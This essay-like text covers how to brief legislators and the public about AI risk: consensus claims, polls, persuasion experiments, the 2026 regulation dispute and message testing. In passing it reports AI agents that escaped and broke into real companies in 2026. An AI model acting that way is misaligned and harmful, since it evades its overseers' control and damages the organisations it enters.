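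An adviser can make the opposite mistake by claiming a consensus that doesn't exist. *Big Picture AI Safety* suggests that this is a danger even when describing the AI safety field alone. It draws on interviews with 17 specialists, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024, and found them more split on many important questions than an outsider might infer. Seven accepted, to some degree, the familiar story in which an AI with the wrong goals takes control of the world, and two explicitly rejected it. Others worried more about extreme inequality or the gradual collapse of institutions. Seven expected the first human-level AI to be much like the language models of the time, while four expected something quite different. When asked about the field's mistakes, some named its support for leading AI companies, and some named its campaigning for a pause.

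These counts show only how many people raised a view, so the ten people who didn't mention takeover may not have rejected it. Everyone in the sample already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from MIRI was available. The interviews left out committed sceptics and some of the most pessimistic specialists, so the full range of expert opinion was probably even wider.

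Companies' statements can also suggest more agreement than exists. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the heads of several AI companies spoke in favour of limits within hours of one another on 30 November 2026. Dario Amodei proposed detailed legislation, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and Demis Hassabis endorsed a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. A headline saying that AI companies want regulation would be accurate, but a legislator drafting a bill to match what they want would have to work from three proposals that only partly overlap.

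An adviser can avoid overstating or understating consensus by reporting agreement separately for each claim. Experts might overwhelmingly agree that companies should report serious incidents, mostly agree that current safety methods are inadequate, and disagree sharply about the risk of extinction. Calling them "united" or "divided" would mislead policymakers about at least one of these claims.

### How officials read the evidence

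In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser tested how national security professionals respond to probabilities. Participants considered risky actions, such as a military operation, with their chances described in either words or numbers. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support the action and more interested in gathering further information. These results contradict many officials' fear that precise figures would make decision-makers overconfident. But when participants had to estimate the probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident. A briefer therefore has good reason to supply a figure rather than ask an official to guess one.

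Giving policymakers more evidence doesn't necessarily help. For *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Martin Baekgaard and colleagues gave 954 Danish local politicians tables comparing providers of public services. The politicians misread the tables more often when the correct answer conflicted with their views on privatisation, and giving them more information did not prevent this. A longer briefing may just let a committee member pick out more evidence for what they already believe.

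Fewer studies examine how legislators react to AI risk, and much of the experience comes from ControlAI. Leticia García Martínez, one of its policy advisers, describes the British campaign in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, she briefed over 70 parliamentarians from several parties. Just over a third were MPs, a similar share sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She also held eight meetings with staff alone. The *Guardian* reported that by December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed the group's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI.

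A similar campaign in Canada began in July 2025 with one person. In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual, 2026), he reports briefing over 135 of the country's roughly 430 federal legislators for at least half an hour each. Over 40 legislators now publicly support ControlAI's Canadian statement. That is at most about three in ten of those briefed, and fewer if some supporters were never briefed. In the United States, ControlAI says it has briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025, but this total isn't comparable with the other two because it includes staff.

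The numbers show that legislators will meet a small group and listen to a blunt warning about extinction, and that some will then publicly endorse it, but not how well the briefings worked. Legislators who accept an invitation are probably more interested than those who don't, and the news about AI was getting worse throughout the period. ControlAI also has an interest in reporting success. It could learn more by inviting legislators in random order and comparing those it had briefed with those still waiting. It could also test understanding by asking each legislator a month later to state the strongest argument against a ban.

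A bill can also have public support from many legislators and still be far from becoming law. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

### The dispute of autumn 2026

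The argument about Amodei's proposals is a good test of fair briefing, because the participants disagree about facts, values and one another's motives. His essay of 30 November proposes five principles for American legislation, as set out in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block a release or a training run. Outside evaluators would have roughly the same access as an employee. A waiting period, which VandeHei and Allen put at 60 to 90 days, would stop a much stronger model from immediately helping to build its successor. The last principle is to moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

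David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture" because of its fixed costs. If compliance costs $5 million a year, for instance, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion but 25% for one that earns $20 million. A briefer can report this argument without discussing Amodei's sincerity.

The seriousness of the problem depends on whom the law covers. In October Sacks criticised a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, that would treat any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations) as a frontier system. The leading models use about 10^27, a hundred times as many, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. A fixed threshold also covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. If the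 price fell by a third each year, a training run that costs $50 million today would cost just under $10 million in four years. But Sacks also wrote that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). This disagreement is narrower than "regulatory capture" suggests, and a committee could negotiate over it.

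Raising the threshold also has a drawback. VandeHei and Allen mention safety advocates' standard reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially those that anyone can download and modify.

Sacks prefers product liability to an approval system, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Courts would make a company pay for the harm its product causes, so it would have a reason to be careful even if no regulator had predicted what would go wrong. The European Union's strict liability rules start on 9 December. Liability works best for harms that a company can afford to compensate. It deters much less when the damage would exceed everything the company owns, and nobody could sue after an extinction. An approval system also doesn't have to protect incumbents. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, answered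 an earlier version of that charge by saying that licensing doesn't always lead to regulatory capture and that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

Other critics distrust Amodei for different reasons. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Amodei agrees with Karpf on that question in his November essay, which warns against trusting self-regulation as a complete solution. Officials may also be tired of hearing from AI leaders. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported that lawmakers and the White House had come to see these leaders as a "monumental political liability".

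Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan are often placed between the two camps, but their proposals aren't simply a weaker version of Amodei's. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) charts views on two axes: how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional habits and clinical trials. The three place themselves high on both. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of human and organisational change will mostly determine how fast society changes. They therefore want to reform institutions and make resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, central to managing the risks. Making AI systems pursue the right goals is only one part of their plan.

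Kapoor and colleagues also disagree with many forecasters about evidence. Most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks whose answers are easy to check. They instead asked AI agents to do open-ended research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test as models improve. If the agents keep failing, Amodei's waiting period will look less urgent.

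### A one-page briefing

A fair briefing needs four parts: the points on which the parties agree, the points they dispute and why, the actions that make sense under several of their views, and the signs that would settle the dispute. "Why" matters because more research can resolve a disagreement about what AI can do, but can't resolve one about how much freedom to give up for safety. In December 2026 a university researcher might send a member of Congress this page:

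**Decision and author.** Should Congress set safety rules for the most capable AI models, and which developers should they cover? I support mandatory testing and take no money from AI companies. I have tried to describe each position as its supporters would.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants compulsory tests, outside evaluators and a waiting period before developers use a much stronger model to help build the next one, because he thinks safety work is falling behind. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, thinks such rules would protect large companies from startups, and would rather hold developers liable for harm. The researchers Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as human institutions change. They would put more effort into reforming those institutions and making society resilient. Some experts and legislators want to ban superintelligence.

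These positions partly overlap. None of the first three involves halting AI development. Amodei directs his proposals at frontier companies, and Sacks has said some similar ideas could be reasonable if limited to those companies.

Experts disagree about how soon AI could automate AI research, which is a question of fact, because the evidence is mixed. Their disagreement over where to draw the line between frontier companies and others is partly about facts and partly about whether missing a dangerous model is worse than burdening a harmless startup. Whether they think officials should approve models in advance or courts should penalise harm afterwards depends largely on how much they trust officials and courts, and on whether they think the worst harms could be compensated.

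Two measures are worth taking under several of the experts' views. The first is to require frontier developers to report serious incidents. Amodei proposes this, researchers could use the reports to find weak points in society's defences, and courts would need the same facts to assign liability. The second is to fund independent tests of whether AI can do open-ended research, since the case for a waiting period depends on the answer.

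The case for a waiting period becomes stronger if expert reviewers begin accepting research that AI agents did alone, and weaker if agents keep failing as models improve. Congress should raise the proposed line if many startups cross it without causing harm, and lower it if a model below it causes a serious incident.

None of the three main parties supports the ban, but the page mentions it because *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports bills for it in both the United States and Britain. Leaving it out would make Amodei's plan look like the strictest option. Before sending the page, the researcher can show each paragraph to someone who holds the view it describes and ask what they would change. If a supporter of Sacks objects that "prefers to hold developers liable" makes Sacks sound indifferent to prevention, the researcher can add that he expects the threat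 of lawsuits to make companies more careful.

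## Choosing messages and speakers for a mass audience

A campaign that wants to reach millions of people has to settle on a few sentences and a few people to say them, because it can't send each person a tailored page or check afterwards what they understood. Both choices depend on what the audience already thinks. By September 2026, most Americans thought AI might be dangerous.

### What the polls measured

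In mid-September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people and wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Two weeks later, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". *Politico* also commissioned a survey of 2,064 adults. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% of them thought it "almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% moderate.

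These results look very different beside the June 2026 poll in which Jain reported how many voters thought extinction likely.

| What people said | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% | The Express Tribune |
| A significant risk or almost certain | 37% | The Express Tribune |
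| Likely that AI will drive humanity extinct | 27% | Jain |
| AI is one of my two most important issues | 6% | Jain |

Jain's poll took place before the summer's news about escaped agents and covered only registered voters, which explains some of the gap. But the wording probably matters more. Someone who puts the risk at 1% can truthfully say they are "somewhat concerned" that AI "could potentially" threaten survival, but not that extinction is likely. Naming AI as one of the two most important issues takes even more concern, because a voter has to choose it over nearly everything else they care about.

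"Priority" is also an ambiguous word. In a July 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". People can agree to any number of global priorities, so this doesn't show that they would name AI risk as one of their two top issues.

Convincing people that AI is dangerous may not make them treat it as important. In Jain's figures, about 27% of voters thought extinction likely, but only about 2% of voters thought so and also put AI in their top two issues. That means about 7% of those who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two (2 ÷ 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 ÷ 73). Rounding makes both percentages rough, but the two groups barely differ. Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. In the same poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries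 but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, where AI has advanced furthest.

Support for halting AI development depends on which alternatives a poll offers. When a Quinnipiac University poll offered four options, 30% of respondents chose to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose to slow down. When *Politico* asked people to choose between a pause and continued development, 48% chose the pause. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause, reported that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate one until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. A campaigner could accurately quote any of these figures, but the 30% probably represents firm supporters of a halt, while the two-thirds includes many people who would accept a weaker measure.

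Headlines then remove any caution in the question. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) describes Quinnipiac's "somewhat concerned" respondents as fearing for human survival. The article is more useful for reporting that 81% in the same poll thought safety more important than staying at the forefront of AI innovation.

The public also differs from many specialists in its main worry. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said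 the same about protecting workers. Most people therefore don't need persuading that control matters, and a speaker who warns about losing it has the harder job of explaining why that might happen.

### Experiments on changing beliefs

In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about the harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and disinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report the experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which tested critics' long-standing claim that talk of extinction distracts people from those harms. Other participants read headlines about AI's immediate harms or its benefits. Overall, participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

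This offers some reassurance to specialists who want to talk about extinction, but it doesn't settle the whole argument. Hoes and Gilardi measured the concerns of individual readers, while the critics were partly complaining about what editors and officials do with limited space and time. People can worry about two things at once more easily than a newspaper can lead with two stories or a legislature can pass two bills.

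Telling people that AI will arrive soon seems to have little effect on their views. In *Future shock or future shrug?* (2025), Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 American adults different accounts of when AI might be able to replace workers in a wide range of jobs. Some read that it could happen by 2026, others by 2030 or 2060. The earlier dates made little difference to people's worries and didn't noticeably increase support for responses such as retraining or a basic income. The experiment concerned jobs rather than extinction, but it suggests that speakers may gain little by stressing the earliest plausible date. They can also be embarrassed if that date passes and the forecast proves wrong.

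Nate Soares gave a much longer warning at Harvard on 11 March 2026. He spoke for about 13 minutes about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, then answered questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, for 35 minutes and from the audience for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared anonymous surveys from the start and end of the evening. Both surveys used the AI Impacts question about extinction or disempowerment, with an added instruction to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Respondents chose from seven ranges of probability.

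Of about 180 people in the room, 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most (54) didn't change their estimate, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The share who strongly agreed that the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

Newcomers changed their estimates most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate, nobody lowered it, and the group's average rose 12 percentage points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. The experts may have already heard everything Soares said, or they may have found the counterarguments more convincing than the newcomers did, but ten people are too few to tell.

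Kestin and Soares report that the results are 3,734 times as likely under the best-fitting explanation as under chance. That number compares the 29-to-6 split with a coin toss, so it is good evidence that the answers moved in one direction. It can't show why they moved, because there was no control group of similar people who answered twice without hearing the talk. Some participants may have raised their answers because they had just spent an hour with a speaker who hoped they would. Nobody asked them again a month later, and the speaker co-wrote the study.

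The audience was also unusual. Its members had chosen to attend a talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their median estimate before it began was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The study shows that an hour of argument can move interested people, but it provides little evidence about how someone would respond to thirty seconds of the same argument in a video feed.

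Another difficulty with counting the result as a success is that newcomers became more confident as well as more worried, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares read such gains as a sign that people had genuinely updated their beliefs. But an hour spent mainly on one speaker's case could produce the same confidence even if the case were unsound. A speaker who wants the public to judge the risk well, not just rate it higher, would need to check whether newcomers could also explain the best objection to that case.

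### Leading with nearer harms

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that mass communication should begin with harms people can already picture. They point out that scientists and company heads had warned about extinction for years, with little sign that the warnings had increased public interest in regulation. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots.

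They offer three psychological explanations. People push away reminders of their own death. People also underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario like *AI 2027* feels unrealistic to them. And they engage less with anything unconnected to their own experience. Nobody has experienced a superintelligence, but a truck driver can imagine losing his work to automation. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture a train of self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 all day and night.

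Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred all this from research on other subjects. Hoes and Gilardi's results count against the first explanation, at least in its strong form, since people who read about catastrophe became more concerned about it instead of dismissing it. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is also an awkward precedent, because it affected public opinion even though it showed the end of the viewers' world. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that viewers in 1983 knew about Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War. By the same reasoning, warnings about losing control of AI should work better now than they did in 2025, because AI agents have since broken into real companies.

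Their main new evidence is a message test. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the messages and asked which was most compelling and which was least. In its simplest form, the score for a message is

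(times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown.

A message scores zero if people choose it as best and worst equally often. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six.

This method is good at ranking messages because it forces people to choose. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so the order is unlikely to be due to chance. But the scores only compare the messages with each other. Suppose a message about jobs would get 6 people in 100 to sign a petition and a message about extinction would get 5. All 100 might still pick the jobs message as more compelling, which would make the extinction message look like a failure. It is equally possible that neither message would get anyone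 to sign. The test had no comparison group that saw no message, and nobody in it had to sign a petition or call a politician.

Each theme has only three messages, so one badly written message can also lower the theme's average considerably. In the mental health theme, a message about a chatbot therapist that made somebody doubt what was real scored so low that the theme's average rises to zero without it. A single message could have had the same effect on the existential risk theme, so the test is better evidence about those 18 messages than about the six subjects they cover.

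In the focus groups, however, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. That is a serious problem for a campaign that wants them to press for a law.

The larger plan is to turn concern about everyday harms into rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. A company that must test a chatbot before releasing it to teenagers, submit to outside audits and accept liability for harm has to develop habits it would also need for more dangerous systems. The plan works much less well for job loss. Safety tests and audits would do almost nothing for a truck driver whose employer buys self-driving trucks, because those trucks would be working as intended. He needs something like retraining or income support, which wouldn't make superintelligence any safer. Children's safety therefore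 looks like a better topic to start with than jobs, although jobs scored higher.

Trippenbach and colleagues warn that even a campaign about chatbots and children could lead only to age restrictions, which would calm the public without giving regulators any new ability to examine AI systems. Opponents might also dismiss the whole subject as a moral panic.

Specialists who worry most about extinction object for a different reason. They say that leading with jobs or children misstates what they believe. By the test from the committee hearing, such a speaker has deceived viewers if she foreseeably leaves them sure that chatbots are her main worry, even if the message performed well.

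A coalition makes this problem easier to solve because each member can speak about their own fear. Transformer's argument that AI safety needs ordinary people on its side is partly an argument for such allies. A parents' group can sincerely campaign about chatbots and a union about automation, while a researcher who fears loss of control can say so. They can then ask together for the measures they all want, but they have to accept that they won't all support other measures. Artists who want payment for their work, for example, may have no interest in a treaty on data centres.

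A single speaker can also start from a nearer harm without hiding the larger one:

"Parents want to know whether anyone outside the company has tested the chatbot their child uses. I want to know the same about far more powerful systems, because my greatest fear is AI that nobody can control. I think there's about a one in ten chance that it kills nearly everyone by 2045. I want independent tests to be compulsory for both."

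### Who should say it

Company insiders can be credible when they warn about AI, even though few people trust them. A Quinnipiac University poll found that only 24% of Americans had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet The Express Tribune reports that about half of the people in the *Politico* survey thought AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, while 26% called the warnings marketing. The two polls asked different people, but their results are compatible, because people can believe a speaker they distrust when that speaker goes against their own interests. Insiders are therefore most convincing when they describe danger or admit ignorance, and much less convincing when they go on to recommend a law.

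Independent scientists seem better placed to make recommendations. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should determine how advanced AI develops, the top three answers were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with the companies fourth. The question didn't measure whom people trust on television, but a public that wants scientific bodies in charge will probably listen to a scientist. However, a scientist the audience doesn't know may sound like one more expert, and the programme can easily find another who disagrees.

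Trusted local figures have the opposite strengths. Trippenbach and colleagues cite studies of voters from the 1940s and 1950s that found conversations with respected people in a community influenced votes more than the mass media did. In *Shifting Republican views on climate change through targeted advertising* (2021), Matthew Goldberg and colleagues spent a month showing Republicans in two congressional districts online videos about climate change by speakers whom conservatives might trust, including a retired general. Republicans' understanding that climate change is real, harmful and caused by humans rose by several percentage points. The researchers didn't test the same words with other speakers, so they couldn't tell how much the choice of speaker contributed.

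A local figure usually knows little about AI and shouldn't pretend otherwise. Suppose a town in Ohio holds a meeting about a state bill on AI testing. The head of the local nurses' union could open by describing an AI tool her hospital bought and how little anyone could tell her about its failures. An engineer who has left an AI company could then say which tests his team skipped, as far as the law and his contract allow. A computer scientist from the state university could explain why more capable systems might be harder to control and give her own estimate of the risk. If somebody asks the nurse how likely extinction is, she can be honest about her lack of expertise and the researchers' disagreement by saying, "I'm not the person to ask, but I asked three researchers and got 1%, 10% and 40%."

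### Staying on the subject and being easy to repeat

Speakers often hear that they should keep their other political opinions to themselves. A researcher with a large following who also posts about abortion gives many of her readers a reason to ignore her posts about AI. The advice has more force than usual for AI because, as Ortutay and Sanders report, few Americans so far think either party has an advantage in handling it. Democrats are more worried than Republicans, but 60% of Trump's 2024 voters in the *Politico* survey saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, and 44% of them favoured a pause.

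The advice shouldn't stop a speaker from answering questions about the president's AI policy, which is on-topic. Two-thirds of Americans already disapprove of how he handles AI, so criticism will surprise few people, but a speaker who criticises the policy without insulting the people who voted for him keeps a large part of the audience. The advice also doesn't require anyone to give up politics. Someone who cares more about another cause may reasonably speak about that and leave AI to others.

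An argument that most people hear second-hand also has to be easy to repeat, and people drop the qualifications first. If each person who passes on a message has a 60% chance of including the speaker's "but it probably won't happen", that part is still there after three retellings only 22% of the time (0.6³). The speaker can make it harder to drop by building it into the claim itself. "There's a one in ten chance that this kills us" is hard to repeat without the uncertainty, whereas "This could kill us, though it probably won't" is still a complete sentence, and a much scarier one, when somebody leaves off the end.

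The reason has to be just as easy to repeat. Far more people could repeat "The people building it say they don't know how to control it" than an argument about how training shapes an AI system's goals, and a sceptical friend could look up who said so. The speaker should make sure the line is literally true. Hubinger said that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence, but "the people building it" covers thousands of others, so "some of the people building it" is more accurate.

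*Talking publicly about AI risk* (2023) describes a year of interviews that Jan Kulveit, a Czech AI safety researcher, gave in Czech to newspapers, public radio, national television and popular podcasts. Using a small language limits how much good an interview can do, but it also limits the damage, which makes it good practice. A clumsy phrase or misleading headline rarely spreads abroad. Kulveit thought the Czech debate had turned out slightly more sensible than the English one, though he took part in it and so isn't a neutral judge. Translation software has since weakened the language barrier, but speakers in any country can use the same method by starting with a local radio station or a library talk, where they can find out at little risk which sentences people misunderstand.

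### Testing a message before using it

A campaign has to decide what it wants from a message before it measures anything, because a message can succeed in one way and fail in another. It can attract attention, as Coxon's thread did from millions of people, or change beliefs about the risk, which the Harvard survey measured. It can also raise the priority people give AI among their concerns, or lead them to take action, such as writing to a legislator. Jain's figures show that belief and priority can be only loosely connected, and a person who ranks AI first may still do nothing about it.

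Suppose a researcher wants more people to write to their representatives in favour of compulsory safety tests. She has two 30-second videos. One opens with extinction, which is what she fears most, and the other is entirely about chatbots and children. She pays a survey company to divide people at random into three groups. Two groups each watch a different one of her videos, and the third watches a video about gardening. Everyone then answers the same questions, and at the end they can click on a form for writing to their representative.

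She expects about 5% of the gardening group to open the form and would like to detect a rise to 8%. The number of people she needs in each group is roughly

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 7.84 gives her an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. With 5% and 8%, the answer is about 1,055 people per group, or nearly 3,200 in all. A test with 100 people per group would reliably detect only an enormous effect, such as a rise from 5% to 17%.

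Her invented results might look like this:

| Outcome | Gardening | Extinction | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can say what the speaker fears most | – | 81% | 12% |
| Puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more | 30% | 37% | 32% |
| Puts AI among their top three issues | 9% | 11% | 14% |
| Opens the form | 5% | 6% | 8% |

The video about children beats the gardening video on priority and action. The extinction video has a clear effect only on belief. The gap between 6% and 8% could easily be chance in groups of this size, so it doesn't show that the video about children gets more people to write than the extinction video. To detect a difference that small, she would need about 2,550 people in each group.

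The first row matters most. Only 12% of the people who watched the video about children know what she fears most, and many others probably think it is chatbots. She decided before the test not to use any version that misled most of its viewers on this point, so she rejects this video despite its better results. She follows the opening with two sentences about loss of control and tests the video again. If most viewers now understand her and 7 or 8% still open the form, the message is both honest and useful.

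She should choose her main outcome before she sees any results, because with four rows to pick from, she could nearly always find one that makes her favourite video look good. She should also contact the same people two weeks later to see whether any effects lasted. After the attack on Sam Altman's home in April, it is also worth asking viewers whether violence against AI developers could be justified. If a video raises the share who say yes, she shouldn't publish it.

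A speaker with no budget can still test a draft on ten people who don't work on AI. Each person watches the draft and, the next day, explains it to a friend without the speaker present. The friend then writes down what the speaker thinks will happen, how likely it is and what should be done. Ten people are too few to show which of two good messages is better, but if seven of the friends write that AI will definitely kill everyone, the draft needs revising.
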